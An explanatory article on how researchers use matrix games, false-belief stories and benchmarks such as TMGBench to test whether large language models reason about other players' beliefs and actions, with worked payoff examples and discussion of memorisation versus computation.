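# What matrix games show about theory of mind in large language models

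## What can a matrix game reveal about reasoning about other minds?

A matrix game is a game in which the players choose at the same time and a table gives each player's payoff for every combination of choices. Economists use these games to study how people decide when the outcome depends partly on what someone else does. Researchers now give the same tables to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They want to know whether a model can infer what another player believes, wants or intends, use that to predict what the player will do, and choose accordingly. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind.

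### Theory of mind and the false-belief test

Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term "theory of mind" in research on a chimpanzee, writing that an individual has one if it "imputes mental states" to itself and to others. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because inferring them can be used to predict behaviour. Their subject, a fourteen-year-old named Sarah, watched short videotapes of a man in a cage trying to get bananas that were out of reach. The trainer froze the tape near its end, gave her two photographs, one of which showed the solution, and left the room while she chose. Sarah was right on 21 of 24 trials. All three mistakes came on a single problem, in which the man had to take heavy cement blocks off a box before he could move it.

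Premack and Woodruff thought Sarah saw the man as wanting the bananas and knowing how to get them. But they admitted that she could have chosen the right photographs for other reasons. She might have recognised a familiar sequence of events and picked the picture that completed it, or picked what she would have done in the man's place without considering what he knew. Later tests of theory of mind have faced the same difficulty, because there is usually more than one way to reach a right answer.

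To test children, psychologists came to rely on the false-belief test, in which the right answer follows from a character's false belief rather than from the facts. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) describes the best-known version, the Sally-Anne test. Sally leaves a sandwich on the table and goes out of the room, and Anne then moves it under the couch. The child must say where Sally will look when she comes back. A child who says "under the couch" has only reported where the sandwich is. To say "on the table", the child must separate what Sally believes from what the child knows. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025) reports that children begin to manage this at around four. Another version uses a container with a misleading label, such as a crayon box full of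 sweets, and the child must say what someone who has not looked inside will expect to find. In harder, second-order versions, the question is what one character believes that another character believes.

### The dispute over story tests

These tests are short stories with a question at the end, so researchers could give them to language models almost unchanged. Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, gave 40 of them to successive versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. The January 2022 version solved 70%, about as many as six-year-olds do. In one story, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", and Sam, who cannot see inside, reads the label. GPT-3.5 assigned a 99% probability to "chocolate" as the continuation of "She believes that the bag is full of".

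Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, then changed the story so that Sam no longer had any reason to believe the label. GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95% when the bag was transparent, 98% when Sam could not read, 97% when a friend she believed had told her about the popcorn, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the false label herself. A reworded question about the transparent bag did put popcorn ahead, 58% to 36%. But GPT-3.5 did, if anything, worse on a second story, in which John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. It correctly predicted that John would think the cat was in the basket, and it gave the same answer, at 99%, for Mark, who had moved the cat.

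Ullman argued that failures of this kind should outweigh a good average. Suppose a machine gets a hundred problems like 3 × 7 right, then fails completely on 213 × 261. Its average score is over 99%, but the one failure suggests that it memorised answers rather than learning to multiply.

Kosinski's revised study, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023), used a stricter test in which a model had to answer 16 prompts correctly to solve one task. The prompts covered the false-belief story, three near-copies in which the character is not mistaken, and reversed versions of all four. In one near-copy, Sam opens the bag before she reads the label, so a model that always answers with the label fails. On this test, the November 2022 version of GPT-3 solved 20% of the tasks, far below the 70% that Kosinski had first reported for an older version. The lack of these controls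 had evidently inflated the original scores a good deal. The June 2023 version of ChatGPT-4 solved 75%.

Failures can mislead as well. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2025), Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues took stories with a transparent container and changed a few words at a time to find where GPT-4 went wrong. It answered about 20% correctly, and did no better when the story stated that anyone could see inside. Adding a sentence in which the character looks at the container raised this to 40%, and adding that she "recognizes what is inside" raised it to 90%. GPT-4 seems to have had trouble inferring that the character recognises what she looks at, but to have been able to reason about her belief once the story supplied that step. The 90% is weak evidence of such reasoning, though, because saying that a character recognises the contents comes close to stating what she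 believes.

The models in those studies have since been superseded. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini as reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The four were nearly perfect on Sally-Anne stories. They also passed most of a set of stories based on Ullman's changes, which de Haan and colleagues wrote themselves in case the models had seen the originals in training. Almost all of the models still failed two kinds of story: one with transparent containers, and one in which the object sits on top of a container, in plain view of anyone who walks in. On a story of the second kind, Claude wrote in its reasoning that this was "a classic false belief task" and gave the answer that fits the classic task. De Haan and colleagues attribute such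 errors to difficulty in picturing the scene. Claude's remark fits at least as well with the explanation that it recognised a famous story and stopped checking the details.

Hu and colleagues, including Ullman, think the two camps have partly been answering different questions. Some researchers ask whether a model gives the same answers as people, and others ask whether it reaches them by the same kind of computation. They compare this with the mirror test, in which an animal counts as recognising itself if it sees a red dot in its reflection and touches its own forehead. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot, but its passing the test would not be evidence that it recognises itself.

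Many story tests are also limited because they ask only what a character believes. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites an example from Gu and colleagues in which Mary picks up a can of mouldy Pringles in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. A model correctly answers that Mary is unaware of the mould, but often fails to use that belief when asked what she will do next, predicting that she will report the mould. Games demand more, because a player has to predict someone else's behaviour and then choose an action whose payoff depends on whether the prediction is right.

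### How a matrix game works

By convention, the two players are Row, who picks a row of the table, and Column, who picks a column. Neither sees the other's choice beforehand. Researchers usually put the table into sentences for a language model, such as "if you choose A and the other player chooses B, you get this many points" (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models*). The actions often have meaningless names, such as A and B. *GIFT* (2026), a paper on training language models with games, explains that a bare game gives the model no familiar setting to draw on, so it has to compare the payoffs and anticipate the other player's move.

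Here is a small example, with Row's payoff first in each cell and Column's second.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | 6, 1 | 0, 2 |
| Row plays Bottom | 3, 1 | 2, 3 |

If Row ignores Column's payoffs and treats Column's choice as a coin toss, Top brings 6 half the time and 0 the other half, which averages 3. Bottom averages 2.5, so Row picks Top.

However, Column's payoffs make the coin toss a poor guess. Column always gets 1 from Left, but gets 2 from Right if Row plays Top and 3 if Row plays Bottom. Right is better for Column whatever Row does, and game theorists call such an action dominant. A Row player who notices this expects Right and picks Bottom, because against Right, Row gets 2 from Bottom and nothing from Top.

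Bottom is then Row's best response, meaning the action with the highest expected payoff given a belief about what the opponent will do. ("Opponent" here means the other player, even in games where the two would like to cooperate.) The belief can be uncertain. If Row believes that Column will play Left with probability *p*, then Top's expected payoff is 6*p*, and Bottom's is 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Top is better only if *p* is above 0.4. The coin toss sets *p* at 0.5, which is just high enough to make Row wrongly choose Top.

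Bottom and Right form a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. Row's payoff would fall from 2 to 0 by switching to Top, and Column's from 3 to 1 by switching to Left. Row would prefer the 6 in the top left cell, but Column has no reason to choose Left.

The definition of equilibrium doesn't specify how players reach one. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* argues that players with enough experience of similar games tend to learn to play an equilibrium. Without good precedents, they can reach one only by reasoning, which is often too complicated for that to be plausible. Researchers interested in theory of mind mostly want to observe this reasoning, which is one reason to use one-shot games, in which players play each payoff table only once. In *Cognition and Behavior in Normal-Form Games*, Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Broseta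 (1998) studied people's first responses to such tables to measure what they call strategic sophistication, the extent to which a player's behaviour reflects an attempt to predict others from their incentives. In repeated play, the same two players play the same table round after round, so each also has the other's past choices as evidence and can use them to correct a bad first guess.

### Three standard games

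Three games come up again and again in this research, and they differ in how much a player needs to know about the opponent.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player either cooperates or defects. With typical payoffs, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Defecting is dominant because it gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does: 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Two players who follow their own interest in a single round therefore get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by cooperating.

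Battle of the Sexes is about a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about where. If both go to the ballet, the one who likes ballet gets 2 and the other gets 1. If both go to the football match, the payoffs are reversed, and if they go to different places, neither gets anything. Neither person has a dominant action, and there are two equilibria in which the couple end up in the same place. Each person's best response is to go where the other is going, so the decision depends entirely on where they believe the other will go.

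In rock-paper-scissors, the winner gets 1, the loser gets −1 and a tie scores 0. No pair of fixed choices is stable, because at least one player would always do better by switching. The equilibrium is a mixed strategy, in which each player chooses at random and gives each action a probability of one third. Nobody can exploit a player who does this, but that player also gains nothing from an opponent's bad habits. Against someone who plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, always playing paper averages 0.25 a round, while the equilibrium strategy averages zero. Regret is the difference between a player's payoff and the best possible payoff against the same opponent, in this case 0.25 a round. A model can therefore play the equilibrium strategy perfectly and show no sign of having noticed how its opponent plays.

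Battle of the Sexes is also convenient for showing how beliefs about other people can be nested. "She will go to the ballet" is a first-order belief, about what the opponent will do. "She believes that I will go to the football" is a second-order belief, about what the opponent believes I will do. The two can favor different choices. Someone who expects a stubborn partner will give in, but someone who thinks the partner expects them to be stubborn may hold out. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2001), in *Stated Second and First Order Beliefs and Decisions in Normal-Form Games*, asked people for both kinds of belief as well as for their choices. Economists also count such steps with the level-k model of reasoning, in which each level best-responds to the level below it. People don't nest beliefs very deeply in everyday thought. Premack and Woodruff put the human limit at about four steps before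 people become uncomfortable.

### Why a correct action can be weak evidence

If a language model plays Column in the worked example and picks Right, it has chosen correctly, and the experimenter has learned that it can compare 2 with 1 and 3 with 1. Column needs no belief about Row to make this choice, because Right is best whatever Row does. The same is true of defecting in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

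If an experimenter draws every payoff independently at random, a player has a dominant action in half of all two-by-two tables. Against each of the opponent's two actions, either of the player's actions is equally likely to give the higher payoff, and half the time the same action is better in both cases. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) includes a sample prompt with such a table. The model has played eight rounds against an opponent and must now choose A or B. A gives it 4.2 or 4.4 points, depending on the opponent's move, and B gives it 9.6 or 7.9. Against a fixed opponent like those in the experiment, B is the better choice whatever happened in the eight rounds. A model that answers "B" may have followed the opponent closely or may have ignored the history altogether. Sobotka and colleagues rightly do not rely on the action alone.

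Even choosing Bottom in the worked example does not show that Row considered Column's payoffs. A cautious Row player might compare only the worst outcomes, 0 under Top and 2 under Bottom, and choose Bottom for that reason. Changing only Column's payoffs can reveal this. If they are swapped so that Left gives Column 2 or 3 and Right gives 1, Left becomes dominant and Row's best response becomes Top, which gives Row 6 instead of 3. The cautious player still chooses Bottom, and the player who imagines a coin toss chooses Top in both tables. Only a player who considers Column's incentives switches from Bottom to Top. The near-copies in Kosinski's revised stories similarly change the fact that should alter the belief while keeping nearly everything else the same.

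### From evidence to action

A wrong action is just as hard to interpret, because a player has to get several steps right to make a good move. It starts with evidence, such as the opponent's payoffs or, in repeated play, the opponent's past moves. From this it forms a belief, which assigns a probability to each action the opponent might take. It then combines the belief with its own payoffs to find the best response, and finally it has to choose that response.

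Sobotka and colleagues look for losses at two points in this chain. Their observation-belief gap lies between the facts of the game and the belief the model forms, and their belief-action gap lies between that belief and a good choice. They use "belief" in the game-theoretic sense of a probability distribution over the hidden facts that matter to the decision, such as the opponent's strategy. They do not mean that the model believes things in the sense philosophers of mind debate.

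In the worked example, Row can choose Top after predicting Column correctly or incorrectly. Suppose one Row player puts the chance of Left at 10%. Top is then worth 0.6 on average and Bottom 2.1, but this player chooses Top anyway. A second Row player puts the chance of Left at 70%, which makes Top worth 4.2 and Bottom 2.7, and also chooses Top. The first player has understood Column but failed to act on that understanding, while the second has misread Column but chosen the better move given that estimate. Their moves are identical, so to tell them apart researchers can also ask each player for a prediction or, with some models, try to read the belief from the model's internal activity. Riemer and colleagues use "literal theory of mind" for accurate prediction and "functional theory of mind" for adapting one's own actions to the other agent.

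People, too, often fail to act on their predictions. *Stated beliefs and play in normal-form games* (Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker, 2008) reports an experiment in which people played 14 one-shot games with three actions per player and stated what they expected their opponents to do. On average, they failed to best-respond to their own stated beliefs in almost half of the games. Their beliefs showed deeper strategic thinking than their choices did, as though they saw the game differently when predicting and when playing. Rey-Biel's *Equilibrium play and best response to (stated) beliefs in normal form games* found more consistency in ten other games of the same size, where 67.2% of actions were best responses to the player's stated beliefs. Choosing at random among three actions would normally produce a best response a third of the time. People do better than that but are far from consistent,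 although no one doubts that they have a theory of mind. A model that acted on its own predictions two times in three in similar games would do about as well as Rey-Biel's subjects.

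## Do models work out an unfamiliar game, or recall a famous one?

The Prisoner's Dilemma is common in textbooks, lecture notes and exam answers, which usually explain that both players should defect. Language models learn from this kind of text, so a model that defects may have compared the payoffs, or it may have recognised the game and skipped the reasoning, repeating what people write about it. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers have hidden the game's name, used less famous games, generated payoff tables at random, and changed the payoffs of games that models know well.

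### Hiding the name and changing the setting

The easiest precaution against recall is to leave out the game's name. The prompts in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) never mentioned the Prisoner's Dilemma, a prison or a crime. But the actions were still C and D, and the payoffs still had the usual order, so a model could probably have identified the game anyway. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) tested 15 models, including Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.2, and found that frontier models were very accurate at classifying games by type. Models that did this well also tended to be good at finding Nash equilibria. Recognising the game may have helped them, or the more capable models may have been better at both tasks.

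Other researchers kept the payoffs and changed the setting. In an early study of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, Lorè and Heydari told the model that it was dealing with, for example, a casual friend or a diplomatic relation. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as separating reasoning about a game's structure from responsiveness to context. According to Sun and colleagues, Lorè and Heydari found significant biases. Around the same time, Herr and colleagues found that models' choices depended on the wording of the game and on which player the model was. Fan and colleagues found that models struggled with ring-network games, which economists use to separate levels of reasoning.

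But a new setting can be a good reason to choose differently. A player who learns that the opponent is a friend may expect more cooperation, and in some games this changes the best response. It does not change in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting is the best response whatever the opponent does.

### A benchmark of 144 games

*TMGBENCH* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) goes beyond the famous games by covering every two-by-two game in which each player strictly ranks the four outcomes. Each player can rank them in 24 ways, so there are 24 × 24 = 576 possible tables. Swapping the two rows or the two columns only renames the actions, so each game appears four times, leaving 144 different games. In 108 of them, exactly one pair of actions is an equilibrium. Another 18 have two such pairs, as Battle of the Sexes does. The remaining 18 have none, so only mixed strategies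 are stable.

Wang and colleagues tell the model that it is a spectator rather than a player and ask for the most likely combinations of choices. The right answer is the list of all equilibria in fixed actions, which is empty for the 18 games that have none. Their main score, perfect accuracy, is the share of answers that match this list exactly, so a model that finds only one of two equilibria gets no credit.

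Wang and colleagues also use two scores to measure consistency over repeated tests, usually four per game. The inconsistency degree is the average squared difference between how often the model names each cell and how often it should. If a model names the right cell three times and a wrong cell once, two of the four cells are off by 0.25, and the inconsistency degree is about 3%. The bias degree compares the answers to a game with the answers to its mirror image, in which the players have swapped roles. A sound method should give the same result for both.

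The first models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and most did much better when they could reason in writing. GPT-4o got 52% right when it had to answer at once and 80% when it could think step by step. GPT-4o-mini went from 15% to 74%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 59% to 80%. GPT-3.5-turbo improved only from 30% to 34%.

GPT-4o's overall accuracy of 80% came mostly from the games with one equilibrium, where it was right 92% of the time. It was right in 54% of the games with two equilibria and 35% of those with none. The games with one equilibrium are easier because at least one player has a dominant action. Each player has a dominant action in half of the 144 games, so both players do in 36 games and only one does in another 72. In those 72, the other player has to anticipate the dominant action and respond to it, as Row did in the worked example.

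Wang and colleagues also wrote prompts meant to bring out theory of mind. In the first-order prompt, they asked the model to take A's perspective, figure out B's action and make a choice, then do the same from B's perspective. In the second-order prompt, they added that the other player may be reasoning about the first player's reasoning. They tested these prompts on only four older models. Each cell below gives perfect accuracy in percent with the ordinary step-by-step prompt, the first-order prompt and the second-order prompt, in that order.

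| Model | No equilibrium in fixed actions | One equilibrium | Two equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35, 43, 32 | 92, 95, 92 | 54, 50, 53 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25, 25, 18 | 72, 99.5, 99 | 71, 47, 68 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86, 68, 47 | 89, 92, 90 | 18, 47, 33 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8, 3, 24 | 66, 50, 60 | 25, 69, 13 |

The first-order prompt raised GPT-4o-mini to near-perfect accuracy on games with one equilibrium, but no model improved on all three types of game. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got much better at games with two equilibria and much worse at games with none, perhaps because asking a model to choose from each player's side encourages it to name an outcome even when no equilibrium exists. When each type is weighted by its number of games, the first-order prompt raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 80% to 83% and Claude's from 80% to 84%, while the second-order prompt lowered them to 79% and 78%.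 Llama did worse overall with either prompt. Wang and colleagues conclude that some models have first-order and even second-order theory of mind. The scores are at least as consistent with the more modest conclusion that the first-order prompt gave some models a useful procedure for finding equilibria.

A model can do almost all of the reasoning and still fail. In one game with no equilibrium in fixed actions, GPT-4o-mini worked out all four best responses correctly. It then listed the pair A1 and B1 as an equilibrium, while noting in the same sentence that A's best response to B1 was A2.

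### The same games as stories

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write five stories for each game, on subjects such as business, law and transport, and had people review them. One story turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a contest between Sarah, who owns a small coffee shop, and Mark, who owns a large chain. Sarah can keep her prices steady or lower them, and Mark can carry on as before or expand into her area. Several models, including GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini, were less accurate on the stories than on the payoff tables alone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the largest drop, on games without an equilibrium, where its accuracy on the stories was less than a quarter of its accuracy on the tables.

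Some of the errors may come from the stories themselves. In the coffee shop story, if Sarah keeps her prices steady, she gets 1 when Mark stays away and 3 when he expands, which makes little commercial sense. The list of preferences that accompanies the story reverses these two payoffs, which changes the equilibrium. A model could therefore lose points by relying on a sensible idea of how coffee shops compete.

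Wang and colleagues made the task harder for newer models by combining several story games and counting an answer as right only if the model solved all of them. The best model tested was o3-mini, ahead of DeepSeek's reasoning model and a Qwen3 model, with GPT-4o far behind. Even o3-mini made mistakes, and performance fell as the number of games grew from three to ten. An earlier reasoning model, o1-mini, had scored 67% when the games came one after another and 60% when they came all at once. These scores understate how well a model does on a single game, because a model that solved each game 95% of the time would get ten in a row right only 60% of the time.

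Wang and colleagues acknowledge that famous games may be easier for models trained on more text about them. To check whether models had memorised the benchmark, they measured perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well. The values were not low enough to suggest that the questions were in the models' training data. This is reasonable evidence that the models had not memorised the wording, but a model can have learned that both players defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma without having been trained on this version of the table.

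### Random tables

In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) removed both the games' names and their familiar payoffs. They tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, on zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Each payoff was a random whole number from −9 to 9, and the model had to give equilibrium probabilities for both players. It succeeded in 34% of 2×2 games, 18% of 3×3 games and 2% of 5×5 games. They report perfect accuracy on textbook games, but don't break that result down by game.

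The scoring was fairly generous. Nie and colleagues calculated each player's regret against the other's proposed strategy, and counted a success if the average regret was below a tenth of the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs in the table. The model had four attempts at each game, and only the best one counted. Even so, it did worse than the cautious player from the worked example, who compares only the worst outcomes and would have succeeded in 72% of the 2×2 games, 74% of the 3×3 games and 28% of the 5×5 games. Adding three solved examples to the prompt lowered the model's 2×2 score from 34% to 10%. Nie and colleagues suspect that it was matching templates instead of computing.

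Besides the missing names, the random tables differed from the textbook games in the kind of answer they required. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the answer is one action for each player. A random zero-sum table has an equilibrium in fixed actions only if some cell gives Row the lowest payoff in its row and the highest in its column. Ignoring ties, the probability that an *n*×*n* table contains such a cell is (*n*!)²/(2*n* − 1)!, which is 67% for 2×2 tables, 30% for 3×3 and 4% for 5×5. Nearly all of the larger tables therefore require mixed strategies, whose probabilities the model has to calculate.

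Nie and colleagues also required the model to output only the probabilities, without any working. This can matter a lot, as GPT-4o-mini scored 15% on TMGBench without working and 74% with it. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, gave a valid answer only 8% of the time in this format, and Nie and colleagues rightly do not treat its near-zero score as a measure of reasoning. The 34% is good evidence that a small model cannot produce an equilibrium for an unfamiliar table without working, but weak evidence about what a current reasoning model could do if allowed to reason before answering.

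### Training on fresh tables

Next, Nie and colleagues trained the model on newly generated 2×2 and 3×3 tables. There are 19⁹, or more than 300 billion, possible 3×3 tables with whole numbers from −9 to 9, so the model could not have memorised them. In one method, the model learned from correct solutions that a standard algorithm had computed. In the other, it saw no solutions and received only a reward that rose as its answer got closer to equilibrium.

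Both training methods worked on tables larger than any in training. On 5×5 games, training on solutions raised success from 2% to 61%, and training with rewards raised it to an average of 37%. Some of this came from allowing the model four attempts. With only one, the success rates were 33% and 21%. Results from the reward method varied widely, with three training runs reaching 58%, 40% and 14%. When Nie and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns, or rescaled all the payoffs, the quality of the answers hardly changed, as one would expect if the model had learned an approximate way to solve the games rather than a preference for certain positions in the table.

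Nie and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect the reward method to work better on new kinds of payoffs. They prove that if no payoff changes by more than some small amount, the total regret of a given pair of strategies changes by at most twice that amount. The solutions from a standard algorithm, however, can change greatly after a tiny change in payoffs. In a first test on payoffs from a bell curve, the reward method beat the solution method by 83% to 50% on 8×8 games. But with more games and more training runs, the reward method averaged 36% and the solution method 49%.

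The trained models failed almost completely on tables of about 12×12. To find out why, Nie and colleagues hid 3×3 games inside 12×12 tables by adding dominated actions, which are worse than some other action whatever the opponent does and so leave the equilibrium unchanged. The model trained on solutions succeeded in 95% of these games, compared with 1% of ordinary 12×12 games, so table size alone does not explain the failures. When the added rows and columns were random, it succeeded in only 6%. Nie and colleagues take this to mean that the model recognised the dominated actions and did not merely spot a familiar block. But random rows and columns change the equilibrium, so a model that solved only the 3×3 block and ignored the rest would also succeed with the dominated actions and fail with the random ones.

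Nie and colleagues distinguish three regimes based on these results. In "semantic lookup", the untrained model connects a game's name with a known answer. In "learned approximate computation", the trained model works from the payoffs. In "output-interface failure", it can no longer write out a valid answer for a large table. Invalid answers explain only part of the failures on large tables, since after training with written working, the model gave valid answers to 93% of 12×12 games but succeeded in only 4%.

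### Familiar games with new payoffs

Another way to detect recall is to change the payoffs of a game that the model knows. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) had already shown that language models generalise poorly to altered versions of other tasks. *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to repeated games. Claude 3.5, 3.7 and 4 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large played against copies of themselves and against simple programs.

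In one version of rock-paper-scissors, Georgousis and colleagues changed only the labels, so that scissors beat rock and rock beat paper. This mainly caused problems for the weaker models, especially Mistral Large. In another version, they kept the labels but made paper's win over rock worth 3 points instead of 1. Many models still chose each action about a third of the time, as they should in the ordinary game, though the stronger models adapted better.

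Although paper now wins more points, each player in equilibrium chooses scissors 60% of the time, and rock and paper 20% each. A player who chose paper more often could be beaten by an opponent who expected it and answered with scissors. A model that still plays each move a third of the time is easy to exploit. An opponent who always plays paper against it wins 3 points a third of the time and loses 1 point a third of the time, for an average gain of 0.67 points a round.

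Georgousis and colleagues describe good adaptation as a shift towards the actions with higher rewards, so a model that plays more paper could count as adapting well. They also mention total scores near zero as a sign that models had not adapted. But a model playing against a copy of itself should average about zero whatever strategy it uses, because one copy's gain is the other's loss. How often the model plays each action is better evidence of whether it adapted.

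They also altered the Prisoner's Dilemma. In their original table, two cooperators got 4 each, and a player who defected against a cooperator got 6. Swapping the 4 and the 6 turns the game into a Stag Hunt, in which the best response to a cooperator is to cooperate. Cooperating then has the higher expected payoff if the other player's chance of cooperating is above one third.

Many models cooperated under the new payoffs and scored close to the maximum. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 had cooperated in every round with copies of themselves under the old payoffs, so the same habit would have worked in both games. Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 had cooperated much less in the original game and remained cautious in the new one. They may have reused the original game's textbook answer where it no longer applied, or they may have expected the other player to defect, in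 which case defecting was still correct.

### The argument that models retrieve their answers

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) offers a general theory of how language models play games but reports no new experiments. Economists often describe human choices as the textbook solution plus a systematic deviation, which Teo calls δ. On this account, people deviate because they lack the memory and attention to carry out the full calculation. In a famous game, a language model avoids these limits by retrieving and recombining solutions from its training text, so its δ should be close to zero. In a game that nobody has written about, the model has to compute and will make errors, but these should follow different patterns from human errors. Teo accepts that reasoning models do compute, but argues that they are limited by computing budget and context length, not working memory.

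The untrained Qwen3.5-9B failed on random tables, which fits this theory but would also fit the simpler explanation that a small model is bad at calculating probabilities without any working. After training, the same model solved many tables it could not have seen, so predicting text does not prevent a model from learning to compute equilibria. Teo's claim about famous games could still be right, because a model that can compute an answer may still recall one when it has one.

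Teo collects evidence that poses a bigger problem for the theory that models recall a famous game. In one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time, compared with 37% for people. If GPT-3.5 had retrieved the textbook solution, it would have defected.

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a different argument against memorisation. In its repeated Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments, language models faced unfamiliar opponents, some of which chose their moves partly at random, and the paper concludes that the models could not easily have succeeded by memorisation. Although the models could not have memorised every sequence of moves, they could have learned a general rule from text, such as copying the opponent's last move, which can do well against many opponents without any new reasoning.

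### Newer models on an unnamed game

*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested much more recent models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Foster used a single family of tables instead of random ones, labelled the actions with neutral letters and did not name the game. The game is a form of matching pennies, in which Row wants to match Column's choice and Column wants to avoid a match. In the version with the smallest prizes, Row gets $20 for a match on Bottom and Right, and $10 for any mismatch. Foster set the prize for a match on Top and Left at $20, $40 or $80.

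In equilibrium, increasing Row's prize changes how Column plays but not how Row plays. Column's payoffs stay the same, so Row must still choose Top half the time to keep Column from gaining by favouring one action. To keep Row indifferent as the prize grows, Column must choose Left less often, with probability 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8. Someone who looks only at Row's payoffs would expect Row to choose Top more often.

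That is what all six models did when they could reason before answering. At the highest prize, they chose Top between 95% and 99.7% of the time. Foster compares this with an earlier experiment by Goeree and Holt, in which 96% of people did the same. Foster also read a sample of the models' written reasoning, including 48 replies from Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and, in Column's role, Claude Haiku 5.5. In all 48, the model calculated the equilibrium probabilities and then argued for a single action. In one, Gemma 4 noted that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, added "But since I have to pick one", and chose Top.

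These models can evidently calculate an equilibrium without being told the name of the game. They may still have recognised it, since matching pennies is famous and Goeree and Holt published their version in 2001. But the game's fame makes the result hard to reconcile with Teo's theory, which predicts that models will stay close to the textbook solution in a well-known game. The models instead deviated from it in the same direction as people, and by almost the same amount.

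Part of the difficulty was producing random choices. When Foster gave the models access to a random number generator, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna came close to the equilibrium probabilities. Gemma 4 used the generator in only 7% of its decisions at the two higher prizes and kept choosing Top nearly as often as before.

### Solving a game and understanding an opponent

Choosing Top at the highest prize is Row's best response whenever Column chooses Left more than one time in eight, so it is not necessarily a mistake. GPT-6 Luna, playing Column, chose Left 23% of the time, so a Row player who knew this should have chosen Top every time. A model can depart from the equilibrium because it misunderstands the game, or because it has correctly judged that its opponent will not play the equilibrium either.

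Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025), in *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, note that most research has measured how closely models follow equilibrium play or how many steps they reason. They distinguish this from strategic thinking, which they define as forming beliefs about other agents, evaluating the possible actions, and choosing based on those beliefs.

By this standard, neither TMGBench nor the random tables test strategic thinking about a particular opponent. In TMGBench, the model observes the game rather than playing it. In Nie and colleagues' experiment, it writes the strategies for both sides, and a standard linear-programming algorithm scores 100% without any information about who is playing. Solving such tables requires consistent reasoning about both players' incentives, which is useful for predicting a rational stranger, but it doesn't require noticing a real opponent's habits.

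Some of Georgousis and colleagues' simple programs followed predictable patterns. One played rock-paper-scissors by repeating a fixed cycle of moves. The Claude models won the most points against it, and Llama 3.3 won noticeably fewer. To beat this program, a player has to notice the cycle and choose the move that defeats the program's next move.

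## How many steps of reasoning about the other player do models take?

A player who beats a program that repeats a fixed cycle of moves has taken one step of reasoning about the opponent. A human opponent might predict the player's move and counter it, and the player would then need a second step to win. Economists count such steps to describe how people play, and researchers have used the same methods to estimate how many steps language models take.

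### The guess-two-thirds game

Much of this research uses a guessing game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. This is a matrix game, though its table would be far too large to print. Economists call it a beauty contest, after a newspaper competition that John Maynard Keynes described. HSE University explains that entrants in such a contest must predict which faces most of the others will find attractive.

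A player who thinks the others will pick at random expects an average of 50 and guesses two thirds of that, about 33. A player who expects everyone else to guess 33 guesses 22. Further steps lead to 15, 10, 7 and so on towards 0, which is everyone's guess in the Nash equilibrium.

Most people stop after a step or two. In experiments that Rosemarie Nagel published in 1995, the average first guess was about 37. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) reports that none of her participants chose 0 and only 6% chose a number below 10.

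### Three models of limited reasoning

The level-*k* model generalizes this sequence. A level-0 player ignores the other players, and researchers usually assume it chooses at random. A level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on. In the guessing game, a level-*k* player therefore guesses 50 × (2/3)ᵏ. In the earlier example with Top and Bottom, a Row player who treats Column's choice as a coin toss is at level 1, and one who expects Right because it is better for Column is at level 2.

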